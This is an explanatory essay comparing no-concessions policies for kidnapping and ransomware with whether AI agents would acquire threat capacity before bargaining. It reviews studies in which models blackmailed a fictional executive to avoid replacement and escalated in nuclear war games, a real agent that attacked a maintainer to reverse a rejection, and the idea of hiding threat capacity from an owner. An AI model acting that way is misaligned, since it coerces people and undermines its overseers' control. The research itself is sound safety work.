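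The United States has officially refused concessions to terrorists since 1973. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) traces the policy to an incident in Khartoum, where terrorists held two American diplomats and demanded the release of prisoners, including Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon said publicly that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the terrorists killed the diplomats.

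The best statistical evidence for such policies is in Brandt, George and Sandler's *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016). They modelled how often political kidnappings occurred between 1978 and 2013 and looked for dates when the pattern changed. They compared the United States and Britain with two overlapping groups: the rest of the European Union, and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay kidnappers, including France, Germany and Italy. The table shows how often kidnappers won concessions.

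| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues found that kidnappers' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries. Over the whole period, the increase was 26% to 57%. Sandler summed this up as roughly one new hostage for each one freed by a concession (Horner, 2016, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*). An earlier study, *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009), compared the effects of past concessions, deaths and violent endings, and found that concessions led to the most later kidnappings.

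Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking at the RAND Corporation since the 1970s, doubts that the American policy deters kidnappers. One database lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans. The two countries with the clearest policies of refusal had the most victims. The number of Americans kidnapped also did not clearly fall after 1973, with 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and at least 118 in the 1990s.

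New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* likewise found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens became hostages after 2001. It did find, as Jenkins reports, that jihadist groups freed eight out of ten hostages from the European Union but only one in three Britons and one in four Americans. Some of this gap may come from the groups' hostility to Britain and the United States, which had led the invasion of Iraq.

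Jenkins accepts that concessions can encourage kidnapping. In 1969 Brazil released 15 prisoners to free the American ambassador. Kidnappers then seized more diplomats and raised their demands, and Brazil released 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government refused to negotiate. Jenkins thinks that catching and punishing kidnappers matters more than whether a government makes concessions, because kidnappings decline where the authorities do this.

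### Why the effect is hard to measure

No database can record the kidnappings that a policy prevented. More Americans are kidnapped than people of any other nationality, partly because so many Americans travel and work abroad. Researchers would need to compare the number of kidnappings with the number of Americans within kidnappers' reach to know whether the policy protects them.

Kidnappers may also take whichever foreigner they find. Suppose 30% of the foreigners in a region come from countries that concede 10% of the time, and the rest come from countries that concede 24% of the time. A kidnapper who can't choose wins concessions in about 20% of cases. If the break-even rate is 14%, the kidnapper continues to take foreigners of every nationality, including citizens of the countries that concede less often. Those countries' refusals still make kidnapping less profitable, but every nationality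 shares the benefit, so a comparison between nationalities would not show it.

Brandt and colleagues avoid some of these problems by following each group of countries over time. But a well-organised group that controls territory may be better both at taking hostages and at collecting ransoms, so hostage-taking and ransom payments could rise together even if neither caused the other. Geography could have a similar effect. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda's affiliates took many hostages in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. He considers the statistical results robust but wants a closer look at such explanations.

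Secret payments make it uncertain which countries refuse to pay ransoms. *Paying terrorist ransoms* reviewed 20 countries and found large differences between what they said in public and what they did in private. The American policy binds only the government, which has generally let families, companies and other governments pay. On New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), the political scientist Dani Gilbert called that policy "one of the great myths of U.S. foreign policy". Kidnappers who expect money from someone have little reason to care about official statements, so the record is a poor test of what a policy of refusal would do if everyone kept to it.

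Many kidnappings are also not attempts at extortion. *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?* points out that a vast number are not followed by any demand. Including these cases in the totals makes refusal look less effective than it is against kidnappers who want concessions.

Refusing to concede can also divert threats to other targets. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the early 1970s, guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead of officials. According to Jenkins, ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Counting only kidnapped officials would have missed this shift and made the policy appear to work.

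### Bans on ransomware payments

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. Ransomware attacks should be easier to deter than terrorism because most of the criminals want only money. But they can reuse the same tools against many victims, and publishing stolen data costs them almost nothing. If each attack costs 1,000 dollars and the ransom is 100,000 dollars, the criminals break even when 1% of victims pay.

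Ransomware victims pay much less often than they used to. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, reported that 85% of its clients paid in early 2019 and 25% in late 2024. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated that total payments fell from 1.25 billion dollars in 2023 to about 814 million in 2024.

Attacks don't seem to have fallen in the same way. Ransomware groups listed a record number of victims on their websites in 2024, but this number is a poor measure of attacks because the groups mainly list victims who haven't paid. If there were 1,000 attacks each year and the payment rate fell from 85% to 25%, the number of unpaid victims would rise from 150 to 750.

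A legal ban on paying ransoms can make refusal more believable, because officials who want to pay no longer have the authority. North Carolina has barred state agencies and local governments from paying since 2021, and Florida has done so since 2022. Attackers still target public bodies in both states. In 2024 a ransomware group stole data from Florida's health department and published it after receiving no payment. It remains unclear whether either law has reduced such attacks or pushed them towards private companies.

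On 3 December 2026 the British government announced plans for a wider ban, which would forbid ransom payments by public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), the ban will be part of a National Security Bill, so it is not yet law. The government has more reason to try to cut off attackers' income because most of the groups that attack Britain are based in Russia, where British police can't arrest them.

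Other companies will still be free to pay ransoms, unless doing so breaks sanctions. Martin (2026) reports in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that the government had earlier planned to make them notify officials before paying, which would have allowed it to block some payments. The new announcement doesn't mention that plan. Medium and large organisations will only have to report attacks within 72 hours and disclose any payment after making it.

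The government also won't publish a full list of the infrastructure companies the ban covers, for security reasons, so attackers may not know which companies can't pay. Suppose a quarter of all victims would pay without a ban, and the ban covers one victim in five. If attackers can't tell which victims are covered, their success rate falls only from 25% to 20%, which is still far above the break-even rate in the example. If they can tell, they have reason to leave the covered organisations alone and attack others.

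Experts quoted by Martin doubt that a partial ban will much change whom criminals target, because criminals usually attack whoever is vulnerable. The reporting requirement could help show whether the experts are right. If attacks on hospitals fell while attacks on private companies rose, the ban would have protected hospitals partly by diverting attacks to other victims. Officials would need reports from before and after the ban to detect such a shift.

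## Would advanced AI agents accumulate threat capacity before bargaining?

Ransomware groups invest in threats because they expect some victims to pay. An AI agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal by taking many actions on its own, could have the same reason to acquire threat capacity before a negotiation. The argument that advanced agents would do so needs five premises:

1. The agent has goals that reach beyond its current task.
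2. It expects to bargain with someone over those goals.
3. It expects its share to depend on the two sides' fallbacks.
4. It can acquire threat capacity for less than the capacity would gain it.
5. It can't agree with its rivals beforehand that nobody will acquire any.

Most writers defend only part of this argument. Those who predict that AI agents will accumulate resources and power say little about bargaining, while researchers who study threats between AI agents mostly ask when an agent would make a threat or carry it out, rather than how much it would invest in threats beforehand.

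The first four premises fit into one formula. Suppose an agent may meet n counterparts and has a probability q of bargaining with each. Threat capacity costs k and can lower each counterpart's fallback by D. Under the split-the-surplus rule, the agent gains ½D in each negotiation. Counterparts may respond less than the rule predicts, so let e be the fraction of that gain the agent really gets. The capacity is worth acquiring if

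½nqeD > k

If the agent's goals end with its current task, later negotiations are worth nothing to it, so the left-hand side is zero. The table uses the amounts from the 100-unit example, where D is 20 and k is 5.

| Situation | Expected gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterpart, certain to bargain, full effect | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% chance of bargaining | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 50% chance, two thirds of the full effect | 3.3 | 5 | −1.7 |
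| The same, with ten counterparts | 33.3 | 5 | 28.3 |
| The same, with one counterpart and free capacity | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |

Moderate doubts about the second and third premises are enough to make acquiring threat capacity a net loss. But an agent still gains from the capacity if it can reuse it against many counterparts or already has it.

### Goals that outlast the task

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm unless people design them carefully. In a later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. Money and computing power would help it win, so it has reason to acquire both, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks. If others already hold the resources, Omohundro expects such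 a system to get them by any means, from trade to murder.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) presents the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom adds that an agent competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to invest in more resources, and that the possibility of powerful rivals complicates the thesis in ways nobody fully understands. Agents usually bargain because they have rivals they can't ignore, so the thesis is least secure when applied to bargaining.

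In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to express the idea mathematically. They treated power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future and aimed to show that, in a certain sense, most goals favour keeping options open. Suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to three, and an agent is equally likely to prefer any of the four rooms. The second door is the better choice three times out of four. But their model has no rival who could respond to the agent's choice.

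Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent may find power useful without pursuing it. Most people could use more money, but many would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people's welfare. Thorstad adds that the known cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal mostly involve simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. By contrast, when Thorstad gave the language model GPT-4o the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider infecting people with tumours to speed up the research. That answer is weak evidence about what an agent would do during a long task in which misconduct would help it succeed.

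Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity, but threat capacity can be much more modest. An agent that copied a supplier's confidential files before negotiating a price would gain threat capacity even if it sought no other power. Thorstad's point that an agent might not pursue something useful to it still applies, but here the agent's other values would have to rule out a much smaller offence than disempowering humanity.

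In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power helps with most goals, but proves that options can't always be ranked by power. In many situations, an observer who doesn't know an agent's final goals can't tell which option gives it more power. An agent choosing between finding a second supplier and acquiring the means to disrupt a rival may well be in such a situation. The claim predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, but an agent that succeeded would have little need to bargain.

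The first premise therefore rests mainly on theory when the agent's goals are its own. That theory isn't necessary when the agent works for a company, because its owner can give it a long-term goal.

### Expecting to bargain, and over what

AI agents are likely to bargain whenever their owners send them to. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) considers companies that train negotiating agents separately and deploy them without coordinating first. An agent pursuing its own goals, however, can bargain only if its counterpart would rather bargain with it than shut it down. That is a much stronger assumption when the agent's developer can easily replace it.

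There is good evidence on the third premise, but most of it concerns people. In the laboratory, people responded to fallbacks less than the rule predicts, and Austrian wages barely responded at all. The AI agents in the hold-up games followed the payoffs more closely than people did. This suggests that e could be high for some models, though those agents were mostly instructed to maximise profit and could not haggle.

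Agents may also disagree about what counts as a fair division. Stastny and colleagues point out that one developer might train an agent to maximise the two sides' total payoff, while another trains its agent to help whichever side would be worse off. Both aims are reasonable, but they can favour different agreements, so the agents may fail to reach one. In simple simulated games, agents that could adapt to several standards of fairness cooperated more but were also easier to exploit.

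This disagreement affects the value of leverage. An agent has little reason to invest in purely destructive capacity if its counterpart's norm ignores fallbacks or resembles the ROSE value. But incompatible norms also make talks more likely to fail, which favours investing in harmless alternatives, since they also serve as insurance.

### Why threat capacity could be cheap

An agent may gain threat capacity without investing in it. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that many skills useful for cooperation are also useful for coercion. An agent that understands what its counterpart needs can propose better deals, but it also knows where the counterpart is vulnerable. An agent that can make believable promises can probably make believable threats too. Training an agent to cooperate may therefore reduce k almost to zero.

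Dafoe and colleagues expect improvements in coercive skill to cancel out when both sides have them, just as two chess players who both train hard remain evenly matched. They expect improvements in cooperative skill to add up. The 100-unit example supports this only if the coercive skill is free, because two sides that spend units on matching threats both end up poorer. If the means of coercion come with useful abilities at no extra cost, both sides keep 50 as long as the talks succeed. Dafoe and colleagues say their argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive abilities, it relies on deterrence, and they cite nuclear weapons as an encouraging example.

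Copying spreads the investment in threat capacity over more uses. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can spread the cost of training a system over millions of copies. A method of breaking into one company's computers may likewise work against many others, which raises n in the formula without raising k much. Copies can also improve an agent's fallback. As Omohundro notes, an agent with copies in several places loses less if someone destroys one of them, so it is harder to threaten.

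Speed also helps an agent build up threats before bargaining. In one of Hammond and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and lets its user choose later. An assistant arranging a large dinner could use those reservations to bargain for a lower price, while the restaurants bore the cost of the empty tables. Rivals also have less time to match a fast agent's purchase before talks open, so the prospect of a matching response deters the agent less.

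Hammond and colleagues also warn that if AI improves cyberattacks faster than it improves defences, extortion could become cheaper, more common and harder to detect. General arguments about agents' goals can't show how far this has happened, which is a question about security.

### Building credibility in advance

The means to do harm are of little use if the other side expects the agent not to use them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes the researcher Carl Shulman's suggestion that an agent could add to its goals a desire to retaliate even at the expense of its other goals, and let its rivals see the change so that they believe its threats. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) similarly argue that an AI with human-level general abilities might alter its goals to become better at bargaining, making threats and resisting blackmail. Such a change would be an investment made before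 bargaining, although it might take very few resources.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) is a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, including commitment races. In the game of Chicken, each driver wants to be the first to throw away the steering wheel, because the other then has to swerve. AI agents, or the people overseeing them, might similarly rush to commit to carrying out a threat if their demands aren't met. If two of them do this at about the same time, both threats may be carried out. Unlike most of this literature, Clifton's account of commitment races is directly about improving a bargaining position before talks begin.

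During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a similar system, Dead Hand, to ensure a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated its leaders. Hammond and colleagues use it to show how an automated commitment can deter an enemy but leave little chance of stopping a mistake. This part of the argument is still mostly theoretical for AI agents. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents able to bind themselves in such ways were not yet widespread.

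### Agreeing not to arm

The same ability to make commitments could let agents agree to forgo threats. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom suggests that agents could enforce deals by changing their own goals and letting others verify the change. The simplest formal model comes from Moshe Tennenholtz, who in 2004 studied games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program.

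Suppose both parties in the 100-unit example submit the same program, which buys nothing if the other party's program is identical to it and buys otherwise. Neither buys, so each gets 50. If one party submits a different program that buys, the other buys too, and each gets 45. If the different program doesn't buy, its owner gets only 40. Neither party can gain by switching, so they avoid the wasteful spending without a court or any trust in each other.

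Real agents could have more difficulty verifying each other's behavior from code. Clifton gives the example of two robots that show each other their code and then press buttons, where neither can be sure that the code it read controls the other's hand. An agent could also show its rival its real code while another program it controls acquires the weapon. Reading a modern AI system's code may not reveal how it will behave, because researchers still find such systems hard to interpret. Hammond and colleagues suggest running a copy of an agent through many situations instead, but they found no examples of real agents using mutual transparency in practice.

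Inspection may also help an agent make threats. A driver in a game of chicken has little reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen. But Clifton notes that a country watching its rival closely would probably notice work on a doomsday device. Whether transparency reduces threats therefore depends partly on whether agents can inspect each other before they commit themselves.

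*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a research summary by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, shows that transparent agents can have their own reasons to avoid the worst breakdowns. Suppose two agents are dividing 100, any division is possible, and a war would leave each with −50. Each agent can adopt a modified strategy that prevents the war if the other does the same. If both do, each gets at least 0, its payoff from giving up the whole 100. For this result to hold, the agents must make fully believable commitments at the same time, and each must believe that modifying its own strategy won't make the other more aggressive.

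This modification would make failed threats less harmful, but agents would still have a reason to invest in threats. If the agents would have agreed on a division anyway, the modification leaves that division unchanged, so a weapon that would have gained its owner 60 instead of 50 still does.

Agents based on the same model might avoid spending on threat capacity, even without an agreement. Hammond and colleagues describe reasoning in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what a very similar agent will choose. If both will probably make the same choice, the agent should compare the 50 they get by abstaining with the 45 they get by arming. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, and an agent that also rejected it would arm.

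Outside inspectors could verify limits on some kinds of threat capacity. Hammond and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods that could confirm what system someone is running without exposing private data. But limits work best for things that inspectors can count or remove. If an agent's threat capacity is a general skill at finding software weaknesses, agreeing to give it up would also remove an ability its owner may need for defence.

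### Refusal, owners and laws

An AI agent could make a no-concessions policy more credible by showing code that always refuses threats. But a threatener could also show code that carries out the threat regardless, which would recreate the commitment race.

A surrogate goal diverts threats to something the target doesn't really value. Clifton suggests choosing a goal that takes slightly fewer resources to threaten than the target's real goals, but not so few that it attracts many more threats. The threatener can still expect concessions, so surrogate goals would reduce the damage from threats much more than they would reduce investment in threats.

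Owners can make spending on threat capacity unprofitable by inspecting agents for it. In the first row of the table, suppose an owner has a one-in-five chance of finding the capacity before the talks. If it finds the capacity, it removes it and imposes a loss of 20 on the agent. The agent's expected gain is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 − 5 = −1, so it does better not to buy the capacity. If the agent could use the capacity against ten counterparts, its expected gain under the same inspection would be 71.

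Some owners may prefer not to oversee their agents. Hammond and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions, but point out that a commitment may be believable only if nobody can intervene. A company or state that wants to make a more believable threat therefore has a reason to remove its ability to call off the agent.

Laws and shared institutions can reduce this temptation. Clifton observes that laws don't typically let people ask to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat. Governments could similarly restrict which commitments AI agents may make. Hammond and colleagues propose identifiers that would let agents build reputations. An agent could still build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to bear the losses from carrying them out and escape punishment afterwards. Hammond and colleagues describe the rules on who is liable for an agent's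 actions as underdeveloped, so liability restrains agents less than it could.

### Acting for a principal or for itself

An agent that faithfully represents a company or a state inherits its principal's incentives. If the company would gain by filling a warehouse or collecting patents before a negotiation, so would the agent. The evidence on firms and governments therefore applies quite directly, and AI mainly changes how cheaply and quickly they can prepare. Hammond and colleagues stress that even agents that do exactly what their owners want can end up in conflict, because the owners want different things.

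At least some of the restraints on an AI agent's owner also apply to the agent. A company, for example, can be sued and may care about its reputation. But an agent told only to get the lowest price might acquire leverage that its owner would never have approved, so the owner has to specify what the agent may not do as well as what it should achieve.

An agent pursuing its own goals would be in a harder position. Threat capacity brings no leverage until the other side knows about it, but an owner who finds out can remove it or shut the agent down. The agent would have to hide the capacity until its owner could no longer respond, like a state trying to finish a weapons programme before its rivals can attack. It might also have fewer harmless alternatives, since an agent without legal rights can't own a warehouse or hire a second supplier in its own name. There is therefore less reason to expect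 such an agent to invest in threats while its owner can still control it than if that control fails.

### Using strength to secure mutual limits

Strength can also help bring about an agreement that limits threats. In *Coercive Cooperation*, the technology theorist Eric Drexler proposes that a state pressure a rival to move away from an AI arms race and towards defences that both sides can verify. Drexler is writing about states that use AI, not about AI agents with their own goals.

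Drexler illustrates the choice with rough payoffs. If both states choose defence, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, each can expect 0, assuming even chances of winning. Drexler thinks informed states with confidence in each other would choose defence, but that they don't yet regard it as feasible. Advanced AI could change this by designing and producing defensive weapons on a huge scale and by helping states verify that the weapons are only defensive.

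Confidence is essential because these payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. A state that expects its rival to choose defence would still gain 5 by seeking domination. If inspectors might catch it in time for the rival to rejoin the race, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 5%. Drexler concedes that the small gap between 95 and 100 may leave out the satisfaction of defeating an enemy or regaining territory. If winning were worth 150, inspectors would have to catch at least 44% of attempts.

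Drexler prefers warnings to threats, using a distinction from Schelling. A threat is a state's promise to punish its rival even if it harms itself by doing so, while a warning only describes what would happen anyway, such as the danger to both sides if the race continues. Warnings are easier to believe and less provocative, though Drexler expects states to be able to make ordinary threats too.

The proposal's weakness is that a state may need offensive strength to apply the pressure. Drexler acknowledges that, under such uncertainty, a state seeking to deter its rival is hard to distinguish in practice from one seeking superiority. The rival may therefore arm in response. The stronger state may also keep its weapons, as the United States did with some of its supposed bargaining chips. Drexler answers that the same companies and technologies could move from offensive to defensive work, so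 fewer people would lose from the change. That could ease the transition within each state, but the rival would still need a way to confirm that it had happened.

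## Experiments on how present AI agents make and answer threats

In experiments, AI agents have started simulated wars, blackmailed fictional executives and given in to threats. But no experiment appears to have let agents invest in threat capacity or a better fallback before a negotiation and measured how much they invested. The existing evidence is mostly about how agents use leverage they already have, so it only indirectly indicates whether they would invest in getting it.

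### Investment before bargaining

A few studies come close to testing whether AI agents invest in leverage before bargaining. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, agents invested before bargaining only when the payoffs favoured it, but their investment helped the other side and weakened their own fallback. Similar agents might buy leverage if it were cheap enough, but they might refuse to buy the means to harm someone because their safety training discourages it.

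*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested how imbalances of power affect negotiations, but the researchers created the imbalances themselves. Agents have more freedom in *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), where they represent six countries that negotiate tariffs and market shares and can also raise import barriers or support their own industries. Agents with a standard prompt reached agreement 75% of the time but scored only 57.1 on an index of economic health, compared with 68.8 for agents that learned from how earlier deals had turned out. The index can't show whether an agent supported an industry to help its economy or to get better terms.

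In the closest study to an arming experiment, from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put AI agents in charge of eight nations, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes. Arms races soon developed, even from neutral starting conditions, and all five models escalated in some way. But we can't tell from an arms race alone whether the agents armed to gain leverage, to protect against an attack, or because they were following a familiar kind of story.

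Researchers could use the 100-unit example as a direct test by offering each agent the means to lower its rival's fallback by 20 units before the two bargain. Agents that followed the split-the-surplus rule would buy at a price of 5 units but not at 12. Researchers could also make the same offer to agents that would not bargain afterwards, to check whether agents were buying leverage or just whatever was available.

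### First strikes in a simple game

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had AI agents play a repeated game in which each chose every period whether to attack or do nothing. Any attack ended the game. The best outcome for an agent was to attack while the other did nothing. The second best was that neither attacked, the third was that both attacked, and the worst was to do nothing while the other attacked.

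Chupilkin used GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. He ran 20 games with each model under each of four sets of rules, for a total of 320. No game could last more than 10 periods, but the agents knew this under only one set of rules.

| Version of the game | Games ending in conflict | Conflicts that began in the first period | Conflicts with more than one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
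| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 51 of 52 | 27 of 52 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% | 59 of 65 | 51 of 65 |
| Two agents, known length | 100% | 60 of 80 | 52 of 80 |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 | 7 of 34 |

When agents knew how long the game would last, many reasoned backwards from the last period and concluded that they should attack immediately. The same reasoning undermines informal promises between firms that know which deal will be their last.

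A third agent adds another possible attacker, so conflict would become more common even if each agent behaved as before. But some agents also changed their behaviour. Sonnet never attacked in the basic two-agent game, yet 30% of its three-agent games ended in conflict.

Messages reduced conflict even though they were not binding. One GPT-5 agent proposed that each side give one turn's notice before attacking, so that neither had to fear a surprise. But in another game, a GPT-5 agent answered a cooperative proposal by announcing an immediate attack.

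Across all four versions, 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in conflict, compared with 32.5% of Sonnet's. The rules may explain part of this gap, because they ranked the outcomes without assigning them numbers. If peace were worth 3 in every period and a surprise attack were worth 4 once, two periods of peace would be worth more than the attack. But an agent that took the ranking to apply to the whole game would attack immediately. In its explanations, GPT-5 often stressed avoiding the worst outcome, while Sonnet stressed the value of continuing peace.

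Agents in this game also had nothing to concede, so the game measures their willingness to strike first, not their use of threats to get better terms.

### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gave agents more ways to threaten and bluff. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Every turn, each side announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

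In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike, which could destroy the enemy's cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of a simulated accident.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear threats or strikes. Even then they only fought less aggressively, and no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions.

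A stronger arsenal didn't help an agent if its opponents didn't expect the agent to use it. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear arsenal but lost all four of its games against other models, which had learned that it would hold back. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six out of eight. This fits the earlier point that a threat brings no leverage if the other side doesn't believe it. But Payne assigned the arsenals, so no agent had to decide whether to invest in a larger one.

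The deadlines came with different scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate. Some of the aggression may also have come from the roles. In one scenario, a leader was told that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this as a reason to press its advantage.

Wording also affected behaviour in another simulation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a dispute over Greenland and found that they cooperated 87% of the time under a neutral prompt in English. Coercive language raised the study's measure of escalation by 0.116 on average, while a reminder of fundamental international law lowered it by only 0.051.

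Threats can also prevent a deal. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, found that when AI agents negotiated as peers, failed talks largely cancelled out the gains from coercion. In the 100-unit example, A's share would rise from 50 to 60 if it could push B's fallback down to 0. If the threat made talks fail one time in four, leaving A with its fallback of 20, A would average 50 again and would have invested in the ability to harm B without gaining anything.

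### Blackmail with leverage found by chance

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known experiments on threats by AI agents. The experiments tested 16 models, each managing email for a fictional company. The agent learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that day and that he was having an affair. Nobody told it to use this information. In the main version, its instructions were to serve American interests, a goal the company was abandoning.

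Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Llama 4 Maverick did so only after the researchers slightly changed the prompt.

The researchers deliberately left the agent with few alternatives, implying that colleagues had already failed to persuade the executive and that nobody above him was available. Anthropic notes that the models preferred ethical options when they had them. The agent also found its leverage in an inbox, without giving anything up for it, shortly before it was due to be replaced. The experiment therefore shows that many models would use leverage they happened to find when they had few alternatives, but not that they would look for it or give something up to get it before a later negotiation.

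Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. It traces earlier models' blackmail to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. When those models had to act as agents, they fell back on what they had learned from other text, probably including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

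Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on examples of AI agents declining to misbehave in similar situations. This reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to only 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for declining reduced it to 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people facing ethical dilemmas, worked just as well.

A model that gets a perfect score may have learned only how to behave in one kind of test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models from several developers still misbehave in other simulations.

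Lynch and colleagues also describe a case from outside the laboratory. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected a change submitted by an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. It acted only after the refusal, so it had not prepared for a negotiation, but it created its own means of pressure simply by writing an article.

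### Deflecting threats with surrogate goals

Other research concerns how agents should answer threats. Suppose Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for his business, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless it leaves the local market. A surrogate goal could protect Bob as follows:

1. Bob makes his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the advertisements.
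2. Alice learns about this goal and believes that the agent has it.
3. She threatens to burn $100 instead. This would cost her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in.
4. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

Since both threats work equally well, Alice has no reason to switch to the harmless one. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat. But he would then be more likely to suffer the advertisements if she ignored the surrogate goal.

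Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. Each included an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money and a pointless threat, such as spending money on pineapple pizzas. The aim was for a model to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one, with no other change in its behaviour. The researchers compared four methods:

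- **Prompting:** instructions explain the surrogate goal to the model.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training teaches the model from examples of the desired responses.
- **Three-step scaffolding:** one prompt asks the model whether the scenario contains a money-burning threat, another asks it to rewrite that threat as an ordinary one, and a separate prompt asks it to respond to the rewritten version.
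- **Scaffolding with fine-tuning:** the same three steps, with a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning came slightly closer to the desired responses than three-step scaffolding, and both did much better than prompting. Scaffolding performed best overall because it had the fewest side effects. Scaffolding changed the models' choices by about 1% to 5% when a scenario involved burning money but no threat, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. Keeping the steps separate also helps because a model that knew the threat was harmless to its user might be less willing to give in.

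The threats were written scenarios, so the experiment could not test whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also old. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers adjusted the prompts to correct both problems, so the results don't show how often an agent would give in without such instructions.

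### Does deflection discourage investment in threats?

Like the version Clifton suggests, such a surrogate goal helps mainly by reducing the damage when threats fail. Suppose again that threat capacity costs 10, the demand is 100 and carrying out the threat costs the threatener 5. If the target concedes 30% of the time and would otherwise suffer harm of 300, the averages are as follows.

| Target's policy | Threatener's gain | Target's loss |
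|---|---|---|
| No surrogate goal, concedes 30% of the time | 16.5 | 240 |
| Surrogate goal, concedes 30% of the time | 16.5 | 30 |
| Surrogate goal, concedes 10% of the time to either threat | −4.5 if it invests | 0 if it doesn't |

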